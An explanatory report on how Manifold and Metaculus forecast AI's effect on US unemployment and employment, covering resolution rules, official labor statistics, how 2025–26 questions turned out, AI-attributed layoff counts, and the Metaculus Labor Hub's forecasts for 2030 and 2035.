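# Manifold and Metaculus forecasts on AI, unemployment and labor's share of income

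## What do the two sites ask about AI and jobs, and who decides the answer?

Manifold and Metaculus are websites where members of the public forecast future events and anyone can read the combined forecast. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, users of both sites have forecast whether artificial intelligence will raise unemployment in the United States, how many jobs it will destroy, and whether workers will keep their share of the country's income. A figure like "19% chance" is hard to interpret without knowing how the site produced it and what would have to happen for somebody to declare the answer YES.

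### Prices and medians

On Manifold, users trade shares with a play currency called mana, which they cannot turn into cash (for a while the site also ran cash-prize versions of selected markets). A YES share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to profit by buying at 0.50 mana, and buying pushes the price up. According to Manifold's FAQ, each order trades first against other users' standing offers and then against an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The site displays the current price as a probability.

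One confident trader can move the price a long way in a market with little trading. Traders also gain much less from correcting a price on 2030 than one on next month's jobs report. In April 2025, a market on AI-caused unemployment above 10% before 2030 stood at 19%. A trader who believed the true chance was 5% could buy NO at 0.81 and expect 0.95 back, a gain of about 17%, but only after nearly five years. Manifold lends mana against open positions, which offsets this a little.

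Metaculus users submit a probability, or a range where the answer is a number, and earn scores for accuracy without staking anything. The headline figure, the community prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus FAQ gives an example that leaves out the weights. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the median is 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins at 20%, then to 50% when Bailey withdraws. If Cedar had said 1% instead, the median with all three present would still have been 60%, so a single extreme forecast has little effect.

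The sites differ more in who decides the outcome, a step both call resolution. On Manifold, the person who created the question decides and has wide discretion, and moderators overturn the decision only in exceptional cases. Moderators and staff can also cancel a market by marking it N/A, which returns the traders' mana. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators resolve questions, and they treat the written criteria almost as a contract. They mark a question Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Neither outcome affects anyone's score.

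### What the official figures measure

Most of the job questions rely on a monthly survey of US households. The unemployment rate, or U-3, is the percentage of the labor force without a job. The labor force is everyone who either has a job or is available for one and has looked in the past four weeks. In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, or 6.9 million people out of a labor force of 170.5 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Labor force participation, the labor force as a percentage of the civilian population aged 16 and over, was 61.8%. The employment-population ratio, the percentage of that population with a job, was 59.3%.

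The unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work. Another 5.5 million Americans wanted a job that month but did not count as unemployed, because they had not searched recently or could not start work. A broader rate, U-6, adds people who are available and have searched within the past year, along with part-timers who want full-time hours. It comes to roughly 7.5% on the November figures.

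These measures can give different pictures of the job market, as they did over the past year. Unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, even though the number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000. Labor force participation dropped from 62.5% to 61.8% over the same period, with most of the decline complete by January. A forecaster who expected AI to shrink the workforce could be right and still lose a bet that unemployment would rise.

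### The missing cause

Whichever measure a question uses, the official figure does not identify a cause. The survey can show that someone has no job and wants one, but not whether software now does the work. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the monthly data are hard to narrow to a single occupation, such as computer programmers. A separate federal survey does count workers by occupation, but its data "do not capture reasons for employment changes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets*.

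The Census Bureau has twice asked employers how AI changed their total employment. *AI and Employment* (2026), by the economist Alex Tabarrok, gives the latest answers, from the winter of 2025–26. Over the previous six months, 2.3% of firms reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Because these are percentages of firms, a company that cut 5,000 jobs and a café that let one waiter go would each count once, and nobody can convert the result into points of unemployment. Layoff announcements are no better a guide. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) points out that companies have motives both to exaggerate and to play down AI's part. The Labor Department has turned to technology companies for supplementary data, Axios reports in *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). Two senators,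 one from each party, are pressing for better statistics, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

For now, anyone who writes a forecasting question about AI and unemployment has to leave the cause out or appoint somebody to judge it.

### Bare thresholds

A question is cleaner when it leaves out the cause. *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?*, by the Metaculus user will_aldred (2024), asks only whether an official series will fall below a threshold, although it carries the site's artificial intelligence tag. In November 2025 the community prediction was 0.3%, from 106 forecasters. With today's population, a ratio of 50% would mean about 26 million fewer people in work. Another Metaculus question, *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low (51.3%)*, includes the words "due to AI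 or otherwise" in its title.

Anyone can check such a line against a government table, so the result hardly depends on who decides it. But disasters unrelated to AI can also push unemployment past the line. Metaculus' *Will the US unemployment rate reach 10% before 2023?* resolved Yes because of the 2020 pandemic. A man who had bet against an AI transformation of the economy described the same problem in the comments on the economist Arnold Kling's blog. He had chosen 18% unemployment as one of his limits, and readers told him that was absurdly safe. He replied that the rate had reached 15% only five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

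### The author as judge

The answer to Manifold's *Will AI cause the US Unemployment Rate to exceed 10% before 2030?* depends on the cause of unemployment as well as its level. In December 2023, after users complained that the title was vague, the author added a rule that the answer is YES only if AI is "directly responsible for at least 3 percentage points" of unemployment, either by letting fewer workers produce the same output or by replacing them outright. A spike with another cause also counts if the lost jobs don't return because AI is doing them. The author promises to use "sober economic analysis" and to wait at least six months after a spike for better data before ruling YES.

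This criterion captures what people want to know much better than a bare threshold does, but it is very hard to apply. Three points of today's labor force is about 5.1 million people, and no agency publishes a list of who is unemployed because of AI. The question's author would need an estimate of what unemployment would have been without AI, and would have to choose between economists if some put AI's effect above 3 points and others put it below. Traders are therefore betting partly on the economy and partly on one person's reading of the economics. One trader asked what would happen if a virus designed with AI assistance caused a future pandemic.

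Prices suggest that Manifold traders had not fully worked through the difference between the two kinds of question. In April 2025, the AI-caused market stood at 19%, while two other Manifold markets put the chance of 10% unemployment from any cause before 2030 at 25% and 23%, according to the list beside Manifold's *Between Oct 15 2023 and EOY 2028, will the US unemployment rate*. That leaves 4 to 6 percentage points for all recessions, pandemics and banking crises in which AI plays no large part. Unemployment reached 10% in 1982, 2009 and 2020, about once every fifteen years, and new technology caused none of those rises. On that record alone, the chance from other causes should be closer to one in four. Metaculus forecasters gave a much higher probability for unemployment from any cause. *Will the US unemployment rate reach 10% before 2031?* (txmerritt, 2023), which runs a year longer than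 the two Manifold markets, stood at 55% in November 2025, based on 51 forecasters.

### A poll of economists

A question can also rely on economists to judge AI's role. Manifold's *When will the US unemployment rate (U3 or U6) increase* requires a rise of at least 3% in either rate and a poll of economists, from a credible source, in which the largest group agrees that AI was "a major contributor". Manifold's staff resolve the question, rather than an individual user.

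This means one amateur doesn't decide the economic question, but the rule is loosely worded. Read literally, a 3% increase would lift unemployment from 4.0% to about 4.1%; the writer presumably meant percentage points. The rule doesn't give a starting month. It requires a rise "directly attributable to AI" but accepts as proof a much weaker finding, that AI was a "major contributor". It also depends on a news agency or pollster choosing to ask. Only two people had traded by December 2025, when the price for 2025–2029 was 20%. The list of answers has no "never", so the probabilities for the various periods have to add up to 100% even if most traders doubt that it will happen.

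### One recession, four questions

Suppose that a recession takes unemployment from 4% to 10.5% in 2028, and that economists put AI's part at 2 of those 6.5 points.

| Question | Test | Who rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| txmerritt (Metaculus) | Unemployment reaches 10% | Administrators | YES |
| will_aldred (Metaculus), with a later deadline | Employment-population ratio below 50% | Administrators | NO |
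| Manifold, 10% before 2030 | Unemployment above 10%, at least 3 points of it due to AI | The author | NO |
| Manifold, rise of 3% due to AI | Economists call AI a major contributor | Manifold staff | YES if the poll goes that way |

The author's rule gives NO because AI's 2 points fall short of the required 3, although that could change if the recession ended and AI kept enough of the lost jobs from returning. The poll could go either way, because AI accounts for nearly a third of the rise, and an economist could honestly call that a major contribution while thinking the recession mattered twice as much. The two bare thresholds give different answers. Unemployment of 10.5% meets the unemployment threshold, but with participation at today's 61.8%, it leaves an employment-population ratio of about 55%, still well above the other threshold.

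If AI alone raised unemployment from 4% to 9%, without a recession, about 8.5 million people would be out of work because of AI, but both of the 10% questions would still resolve NO. Those job losses could count only under the poll wording.

Metaculus has since tried another way to identify the cause. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts on US work for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The questions mostly leave AI out of their criteria, and Metaculus acknowledges that it cannot attribute the predicted changes to AI alone. So it also asks forecasters what employment would be if AI's benchmark scores stagnated, and what it would be if the economy kept growing. If the employment forecast barely changes when AI is assumed to stagnate, AI is not driving the forecast. This is a sensible check on what forecasters believe, but it won't show afterwards why a particular job disappeared.

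### "50% of human jobs"

Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?* had a wrong number in its criteria. It was to resolve when U-6 reached 50%, or when labor force participation fell by half from its 2024 level of 62.5%. Half of 62.5% is 31.3%, but the author gave the figure as 46.9%. The author probably copied it from a sister market, *Before what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?*, where it is correct. As written, the market could have resolved as if half of all jobs were lost when participation had fallen by only a quarter. The criteria also didn't require AI to be the cause, and a commenter noted that bad economic policy could trigger them.

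Another version of the same market, with seven traders, had the correct 31.3% but still resolved as N/A on 26 March 2025. Its author explained that it "was not clearly phrased". The problem was probably the answer list, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2035, but only one answer could win. The author's replacement, Manifold's *In what year will Al take 50% of human jobs?*, uses decades instead, drops the disputed figure and specifies US statistics. Its first option is 2030–2039, so it has no option for the 2020s. A user noticed the same gap in the new 25% market, Manifold's *In what year will Al take 25% of human jobs?*, and guessed that it would also resolve as N/A.

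In the comments on a related Manifold market, *Will AI take 50% of human jobs before 2045?*, a user imagined AI taking 60% of all jobs, with half of the people affected searching forever and the other half giving up. He put the resulting unemployment rate at 30%. It would be about 43%, because people who give up leave the labor force. Of every 100 workers, 30 would be searching and 40 would still have jobs. His point holds, though, because the rate would still be below 50%. The market's author responded by adding the participation test, but in this example participation would fall only from 62.5% to about 44%, well above the 31.3% threshold. If the jobs were lost gradually, most of those who had given up would also have gone a year without searching, so U-6 would no longer count them and could stay below 50% too. The market could therefore resolve NO after AI had taken well over half of all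 jobs. The same user suggested a better measure, the employment-population ratio for people aged 25 to 54, which falls whether or not people who lose their jobs keep looking.

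## How did the unemployment forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turn out?

US unemployment rose a little in 2025, fell in 2026 and stayed well below the levels in most of the forecasting questions. The rate was 4.2% in November 2024. The first official figure for November 2025 was 4.6%, according to *Question #3 for 2026* (2026), by the economics blog Calculated Risk. The government later revised that to 4.5%, and by November 2026 the rate had dropped to 4.0%. It has been below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). So every question that required a rate of 5% or more in 2025 came out NO on the official data, and the equivalent questions for 2026 are on track to do the same, with one month left.

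Some Manifold traders had expected much worse, apparently because of tariffs more than AI. On 4 April 2025, two days after the White House announced sweeping new tariffs, the list beside Manifold's *US unemployment rate EOY2024* showed a 59% chance that unemployment would reach 5.5% in 2025. By late April the chance had risen to 70%, although the actual rate was about 4.2%. Some of these probabilities were based on very little trading. In Manifold's *What will the unemployment rate be in June 2025?*, four traders had left a 36% chance of a rate above 5.5%, a 35% chance of 4% or lower, and only a 29% chance of a rate in between, where it already was.

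Metaculus forecasters gave very low probabilities to much larger falls in employment. Metaculus' *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low* (2023) is about a ratio below 51.3%, which today would mean about 22 million fewer people in work.

The table gives forecasts from two dates where both forecasts survive. "Not found" means the surviving copies of the page don't show a ruling, so only the official data indicate the answer.

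| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Official data | Site's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: unemployment at least 5% in 2025 | 28% (June 2025) | 4% (17 Dec 2025) | No, peak of 4.6% | Not found |
| Manifold: at least 5.5% in 2025 | 70% (late April 2025) | 13% (undated) | No | Not found |
| Manifold: at least 6.5% in 2025 | 38% (late April 2025) | 3% (17 Dec 2025) | No | Not found |
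| Manifold: AI "directly tied" to a rise by end of 2025 | 23% (14 Oct 2025) | 2% (17 Dec 2025) | Rate rose, cause disputed | Not found |
| Manifold: software engineers above 6% by Sept 2025 | 26% (July 2025) | 12% (14 Oct 2025) | 3.9% for the nearest category | NO, 26 Dec 2025 |
| Manifold: above 6% in 2026 | 36% (17 Dec 2025) | None found | No through November | Pending |
| will_aldred (Metaculus): employment ratio below 50% before 2027 | 0.2% (Oct 2025) | 0.3% (Nov 2025) | No through November, now 59.3% | Pending |
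| Metaculus: ratio below 51.3% in 2023 | None found | None found | No | No |
| Metaculus: the same in 2024 | 0.1% (Dec 2024) | None found | No, about 60% | Not found |
| Metaculus: the same in 2026 | 3% (Dec 2024) | 1–2% (Nov 2025) | No through November | Pending |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish the December 2026 figures on 8 January 2027. For the 6% market to resolve YES, unemployment would have to rise by more than two percentage points in a month, which in the postwar data has happened only in April 2020. The same release will revise five years of seasonally adjusted rates, but such revisions usually change a month's rate by only about a tenth of a point.

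Questions with lower thresholds did come out YES. Manifold's *US unemployment above 4.5% before 2029?* resolved YES on 21 December 2025, three years before its deadline, based on the 4.6% figure. That figure was later revised to 4.5%, which still meets the criteria ("reaches or exceeds") but not the title ("above 4.5%"). Manifold's *Will unemployment in the US be higher in September 2026*, a comparison with September 2022 or September 2024, stood at 52% in February 2025. The rate in September 2026 was 4.2%, up from 3.5% in September 2022 and 4.1% in September 2024, so the answer is YES, though this is another question for which no record of Manifold's ruling survives.

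### The questions about software engineers and AI

A commenter on Manifold's *Will the unemployment rate for software engineers exceed 6%* objected that the official statistics have no category for software engineers. A report generated by Anthropic's model Claude and posted on the page instead used the wider category of computer and mathematical occupations. Unemployment in that category was 3.9% in September 2025, up from 2.5% a year earlier but still well below 6%. The report also cited a New York Fed figure of 6.1% for recent computer science graduates. The market sensibly resolved NO, although traders who bet YES because software work was getting harder to find were right about the direction.

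A question with looser criteria attracted far more traders. Manifold's *Will some U.S. software engineers be negatively affected financially due to AI* had 194 traders and needed only three articles from reputable news organizations saying that this had happened to resolve YES. Its probability rose from 65% in June 2025 to 98% by October, and it resolved YES on 1 January 2026. Some engineers presumably did lose income to AI that year, but three articles aren't enough to establish how many.

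The "directly tied" market is the hardest to assess. Unemployment rose during 2025, but economists disagree about whether AI contributed. The market's fall from 23% to 2% suggests that traders expected the judge to rule NO, but there is no ruling to score the forecast against.

Some smaller questions have no known resolution yet. In March 2026, Manifold's *Unemployment rate for new college grads increases in 2026?* gave a 70% chance that the average rate for graduates aged 20 to 24 would rise, which can't be settled until the December data are available. No published resolution was found for two others. Manifold's *Will there be more software developers employed in the United States* stood at 69% in May 2026 for growth over the year to June. In Metaculus' *How many people will work in these AI-automatable jobs in the US* (2024), 12 forecasters gave a median of 348,000 workers for May 2025.

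### Brier scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Judged against the official data, the 5% market scores 0.078 on its June price of 28%, 0.044 on its October price of 21%, and 0.0016 on its December price. The software engineers' market scores 0.068 in July and 0.014 in October. The 5.5% market scores 0.49 on its late April price, about twice the score of a 50% forecast.

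Most of the improvement between June and December came from having less of the year left to predict. By 17 December the government had published every unemployment figure for 2025 except December's (there was no October figure because a shutdown had prevented the survey), and the latest was 4.6%. Only a rise of 0.4 points in one month could have produced a YES, so anyone who looked up the rate could have scored about as well as the market. On the same day the market on 6.5% unemployment still stood at 3%, although a YES would have required a rise of nearly two points. Probably nobody thought it worth the trouble to bet against it for a few mana.

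On the 2023 question about the 51.3% threshold, the Metaculus community earned a baseline score of 99.1, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. That corresponds to an average probability of about 99.4% on the right answer. Its peer score, which measures how much a forecast beat those of other participants, was only 1.2, because nearly everyone knew that employment wasn't about to collapse.

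The June price of 28% is a better test, but one outcome can't show that it was wrong, because events with a 28% chance don't happen 72% of the time. When the answer is NO, the lowest forecast gets the best score even if the reasoning behind it was careless.

Calibration means that, of all the events given a 30% chance, about 30% happen. Testing it takes many questions with separate causes. If three independent events each have a 30% chance, none of them will happen about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), and it takes around 80 such events to tell a true frequency of 20% from one of 30% with reasonable confidence. The unemployment markets are far from independent. Once the rate stayed below 5%, the markets on 5%, 5.5% and 6.5% all had to resolve NO. Most of the NOs in the table came about because the US didn't have a severe recession.

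Some prices may still have been too high when traders set them. Traders gave a 36% chance that unemployment would exceed 6% in 2026, which would take a rise of about 1.5 points in roughly a year. In the past forty years, that has happened only around the recessions of 1990, 2001, 2008 and 2020, so a reasonable starting guess would have been nearer 10%. A similar question on Polymarket, where people bet real money, stood at 13% on 18 May 2026, according to Orrery's *Will US unemployment reach at least 6.0% in 2026?* (2026). By then, however, several months of the year had passed without a spike.

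### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

While unemployment was falling, employers were blaming AI for a growing number of layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tallies the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November, or 21% of all announced cuts, and 214,218 since 2023.

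Those numbers agree with the firm's own publications. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives total cuts of 692,510 for the eleven months, and 142,393 is 21% of that. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 71,825 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 through 2025. Adding this year's 142,393 gives 214,218.

A few large announcements can make up most of a month's announced job cuts. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut 20–30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI. Ohio, where the company is based, had the most cuts of any state, 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan probably explains much of the November jump, and many of the people affected will keep their jobs for years.

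The count may exaggerate AI's role for other reasons too. Employers choose which reason to give, and nobody checks it. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspects that some companies attribute ordinary cuts to AI to make them more appealing to investors (Fortune, 2026). Some companies only hope that AI will do the work later. An announced cut may also never happen, or may happen through retirements.

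But the count also misses companies that cut jobs without mentioning AI, and companies that stop replacing people who leave. If AI mainly makes firms hire fewer graduates, Challenger's total could stay at zero while young people struggle to find work.

AI-attributed job cuts can easily rise while unemployment falls, partly because there are so few of them. Even if all 142,393 people had lost their jobs this year and none had found another or stopped looking, the unemployment rate would be less than 0.1 percentage points higher. Ordinary layoffs and discharges run at over 1.5 million a month. Another reason is that all other announced cuts fell by about 566,000 compared with the first eleven months of 2025, while AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000. Much of that drop came from the federal government, where DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting program, had accounted for 293,753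 cuts in 2025.

Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, also cites stronger hiring. In the firm's *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), he said AI was "shifting the labor market" but not dismantling it. Hiring plans are weak evidence for this, however, because about 72% of the hiring that employers have announced in 2026 is seasonal.

No Manifold or Metaculus question settled by the Challenger count has turned up, but Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet real money, had one. ClearMarket's *Will AI be the #1 reason for job cuts in May?* showed a 69% chance in early June 2026, eight days before the market was due to resolve. AI was the top reason, accounting for 38,579 of the 97,006 cuts announced in May, according to CME Group. If Kalshi resolved the market to Yes, the 69% forecast has a Brier score of 0.096.

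### How much unemployment has AI caused?

Research up to the end of 2025 gave conflicting answers about AI's effect on jobs. The Budget Lab at Yale and the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and recent changes in its employment or unemployment. In a September 2025 analysis, the St. Louis Fed found some evidence that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since 2022. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs. These results can all be true if AI has harmed only a small group of workers.

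*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve Board economists for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, provides the most useful estimate so far. It estimates that the natural rate of unemployment has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since the arrival of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The natural rate is the unemployment that remains after setting aside the effects of the business cycle.

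They matched people in the monthly household survey with two measures: how many of their occupation's tasks AI could perform, and how often job postings in their field asked for AI skills. Workers who scored high on both still had lower unemployment than others, but their rate had risen more. These workers were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't losing jobs noticeably faster.

A simple model shows how that raises unemployment without any extra layoffs. If a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at *s* / (*s* + *f*). With *s* at 1% and *f* at 24%, unemployment is 4.0%. If *f* drops to 22.8% and *s* doesn't change, it rises to 4.2%. Ahn and Carollo estimated the underlying trends in both rates for groups with different exposure to AI, then used them in a model of this kind. A second method, based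 on how unevenly job prospects were spread across workers, gave an estimate of 0.1 to 0.15 points.

The paper attaches "considerable uncertainty" to its main estimate, and some uncertainty is warranted. Many of the workers most exposed to AI are in industries that hired heavily in 2021 and then pulled back as interest rates rose. The paper controls for industry and general conditions, but the effects of that hiring surge and pullback are hard to separate from AI's.

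Taken at face value, 0.2 points is about 340,000 people, and a fifteenth of the 3 points that Manifold's market on AI-caused unemployment requires. It is also compatible with a falling headline rate, since unemployment in November 2026 might have been closer to 3.8% without AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, who sees no sign in the data that AI is replacing workers en masse. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, argues in Fortune (2026) that this is because Claude doesn't handle every task in any of the occupations that the Labor Department catalogs, so people still have to direct the work and catch mistakes. Anthropic sells Claude, but McCrory's conclusion is less dramatic than the warnings of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The job-finding rate for highly exposed workers,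 which drives the Fed economists' estimate, had recently begun to recover when they published it in July.

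## How have expectations moved since ChatGPT, and what is forecast for 2030?

The effect of ChatGPT's release on these forecasts can't be measured, because no forecast for 2027 or later has been found that was made before September 2024. Since then, Metaculus users have raised their probability of very high unemployment from any cause, while the main Manifold market on AI-caused unemployment barely moved during 2025. The Labor Hub's forecasters expect total employment in 2030 to be slightly below its 2025 level, with a one-in-four chance of a fall of more than 6%.

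### The surviving price histories

Metaculus' *What will be the annual US unemployment rate in 2027?* (2022) opened in July 2022, four and a half months before ChatGPT came out. In November 2024, its 14 forecasters had a median of 6.16%, with a middle range (the 25th to 75th percentile) of 4.2% to 8.1%. The median was the same in February 2025, and a year later it was 6.19%, according to *AI Employment Futures* (2026), a website that turns forecasts into job scenarios. Such a small change over fifteen months suggests that few of the 14 updated their forecasts. The median now looks much too high, because unemployment is 4.0%, below the middle range, and would have to jump by more than two points almost at once to average 6.2% over 2027.

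The clearest rise is in txmerritt's question on whether unemployment will reach 10% before 2031. The forecast rose from 39% in September 2024, according to the list beside pedroacosta's *Will the US unemployment rate exceed 5% before 2025?*, to 55% in November 2025. It should have fallen slightly, since less time remained before the deadline. The rise may not be due to AI, because the question counts unemployment from any cause and the actual rate rose from 4.1% to 4.5% between the two dates. The question had 51 forecasters at the later date, but there is no count for 2024, so it is unclear how many were new.

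The Manifold market on AI-caused unemployment above 10% was already running in 2023, but its earliest surviving price is from April 2025, when it stood at 19% with 150 traders. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. If traders reacted, the price was back at 19% by 14 October, when Manifold listed it again. It was listed at 18% on 17 December. Because less time remained for the event to happen, these prices imply a slight rise in its yearly chance, from about 4.4% in April to about 4.8% in December if spread evenly over the time left. No price from 2026 was found.

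A broader Manifold market moved much more. *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, resolves YES if GDP, unemployment or productivity changes by clearly more than ordinary variation and most economists attribute the change directly to AI. Its comments record trades at 38% to 44%, many probably from around the start of 2025. The price was 23% in October 2025 and 31% in December, and *AI Employment Futures* reports 44% for February 2026. So the price returned to about its level of a year earlier. The market is also a weak measure of expectations about jobs, since a productivity boom with full employment would resolve it YES.

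Some of these movements are probably noise. Over the same two months in late 2025, a Manifold market on whether artificial general intelligence would cause US nominal GDP to at least double by 2035 rose from 27% to 64%, though nothing in the economy justified a change that large.

Metaculus's questions about extreme job losses show a similar problem. In October 2025, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that 20 million Americans would be laid off from private-sector jobs in a single quarter before 2030, according to the list beside Metaculus's *Will unemployed US citizens be provided with average benefits* (2025). That is roughly four times the usual number of layoffs in a quarter. By June 2026 the figure was 16%, but the number of forecasters had also risen, to 33, and the newcomers may have been more pessimistic than the original 14. Metaculus's *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio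 fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024) was at 1% in both November 2025 and June 2026. A ratio that low would require employment to fall by about half.

### Two questions that look like a trend

In October 2024, about 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters met in Boston for the Threshold 2030 conference. They wrote about three possible levels of AI capability, and some imagined 40% unemployment if AI outperformed people at all cognitive work. *AI Employment Futures* reports that their own forecasts for 2030 were much milder, with 9% fewer programmers and 6% more physicians.

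The conference also produced two Metaculus questions with the same wording, on the percentage of current workers whom AI will replace "end-to-end" in 2030, meaning that it does the whole job. Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024), the version for the open community, had a median of 14.1% in July 2025, with a middle range of 6.2% to 27.6% from 22 forecasters. The other question, which has the same title, had a median of 9.75% in June 2026, with a middle range of 4.3% to 19.9% from 15 forecasters. Different people answered the two questions, so the difference of almost a third between the medians may not mean that expectations fell.

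Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment. Today, 9.75% of employed Americans is about 16 million people. Those who found other work would still count as replaced, so forecasters could expect AI to take over many jobs and still expect total employment to change very little.

### The Labor Hub's forecasts

Metaculus launched the Labor Hub in April 2026 with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. Anyone can forecast on it. Metaculus also employs five Pro Forecasters, chosen from its best scorers. Each must have forecast on at least 75 scored questions and must explain their reasoning. Their forecasts go into the community prediction with everyone else's. Metaculus will award the prizes for accuracy in 2031 and 2036.

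The Hub's main page gives a "median overall employment forecast" of +1% for 2027, −0.5% for 2030 and −4% for 2035. These are probably one forecaster's estimates, because they head a first-person comment and were the same in June and December. The forecasts below come from Metaculus's statistics table, which uses data from 5 December 2026. Middle ranges are in brackets, and changes are relative to 2025.

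| Measure | 2027 | Forecasters | 2030 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | 0% (−2.3% to +1.8%) | 46 | −0.9% (−6.2% to +3.2%) | 42 |
| Software developers employed | −1.4% (−6.5% to +2.5%) | 42 | −6.7% (−21.9% to +5.3%) | 45 |
| New graduates' unemployment rate | 7.9% (6.0% to 10.1%) | 38 | 9.5% (7.1% to 11.7%) | 39 |
| Long-term unemployment rate | No forecast | – | 2.8% (1.5% to 4.9%) | 35 |

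At today's level of employment, the median forecast for 2030 means about 1.5 million fewer people in work, and the middle range runs from about 10 million fewer to 5 million more. Forecasters expect the long-term unemployment rate, the percentage of the labor force out of work for 27 weeks or longer, to nearly triple from about 1%, its level when the Hub launched. They expect total employment to change much less than the mix of occupations, with the number of registered nurses growing by 7.7% by 2030 and the number of software developers shrinking.

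The forecasters behind the medians disagree about how quickly companies will act on what AI can do. Patrick Molgaard, a Pro Forecaster, notes that the number of people processing photographic film took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had already made the work obsolete. Another forecaster expects jobs to last until 2030 because many include at least one step that still needs a person, and because cheaper services attract more customers, but thinks AI will have improved enough by 2035 to outweigh both effects. According to Metaculus's launch post, Ľuboš Saloky, also a Pro Forecaster, expects employment to fall by about 11% by 2035 after accounting for people who give up looking for work. That is close to the bottom of the Hub's current middle range for that year.

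### What changed after the launch?

The forecasts for 2035 were considerably more pessimistic at launch than they are now. The table shows the three occupations that forecasters expected at launch to suffer most: software developers, financial specialists and services sales representatives. The June figures come from Metaculus's table of 5 June 2026.

| Forecast for 2035 | Launch | 5 June 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
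|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | about −3% | −2.0% | −2.2% |
| The three occupations, average | −17.2% | −6.3% | −9.6% |
| New graduates' unemployment rate | 12% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 6.1% | 4.8% | 3.9% |

The Hub changes the members of its worst-hit group as the forecasts change. By June, lawyers had replaced financial specialists, and the new three averaged −8.3%. Whichever membership is used, most of the improvement since launch had come by early June. A change in who was forecasting is a more likely explanation than news, because it is hard to think of any news in those few weeks that would have cut expected job losses by half or more. The launch figures came from the first round of forecasting, when the five professionals probably made up a much larger part of the group. Metaculus's launch post didn't give forecaster counts, so this can't be confirmed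 from the published figures.

The evidence is better for June to December. The number of people forecasting financial specialists' employment in 2035 rose from 28 to 48, and the median forecast fell from −2.8% to −9.7%. The group was so divided that the 20 newcomers could have moved the median that far even if none of the original 28 changed their forecasts. Forecasts for the other occupations also moved in ways that are hard to connect with advances in AI. The forecast for restaurant servers in 2035 went from 8.2% growth to a 1.8% decline, while the one for lawyers improved from −9.0% to −5.2%. Both questions had also gained about 20 forecasters.

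Some forecasters may also have changed their minds. By August, Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* had 57 forecasters, up from 47 in June, and its list of key factors had new entries, such as the idea that cheaper software leads to more software projects. Between June and December, the median forecast decline for 2030 shrank from 7.9% to 6.7%, but the decline for 2035 grew from 8.1% to 10.4%, so the new arguments can't have persuaded people about the longer term. Metaculus would have to publish how the same individuals' forecasts changed to show whether the medians moved because people changed their minds or because new people joined.

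### How much of the forecast is due to AI?

When the Hub's forecasters assume that AI's benchmark scores stagnate, their median forecast for the change in employment by 2030 is +0.86% (5 December, 36 forecasters), compared with −0.94% without that assumption. The gap is 1.8 percentage points, or about 2.9 million workers at today's level of employment.

In June the gap was only 0.28 points (−0.56% against −0.84%). By December it had grown more than sixfold because the stagnation forecast rose while the ordinary forecast hardly moved. Seven more people had answered the stagnation question by then. The gap isn't a reliable measure of AI's effect, because it changed so much in six months and so few people made the forecasts.

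The gap is also between the forecasts of two groups that may only partly overlap. Metaculus plans to compare the conditional forecasts using one set of people, probably its five professionals, which would fix this but make the sample even smaller.

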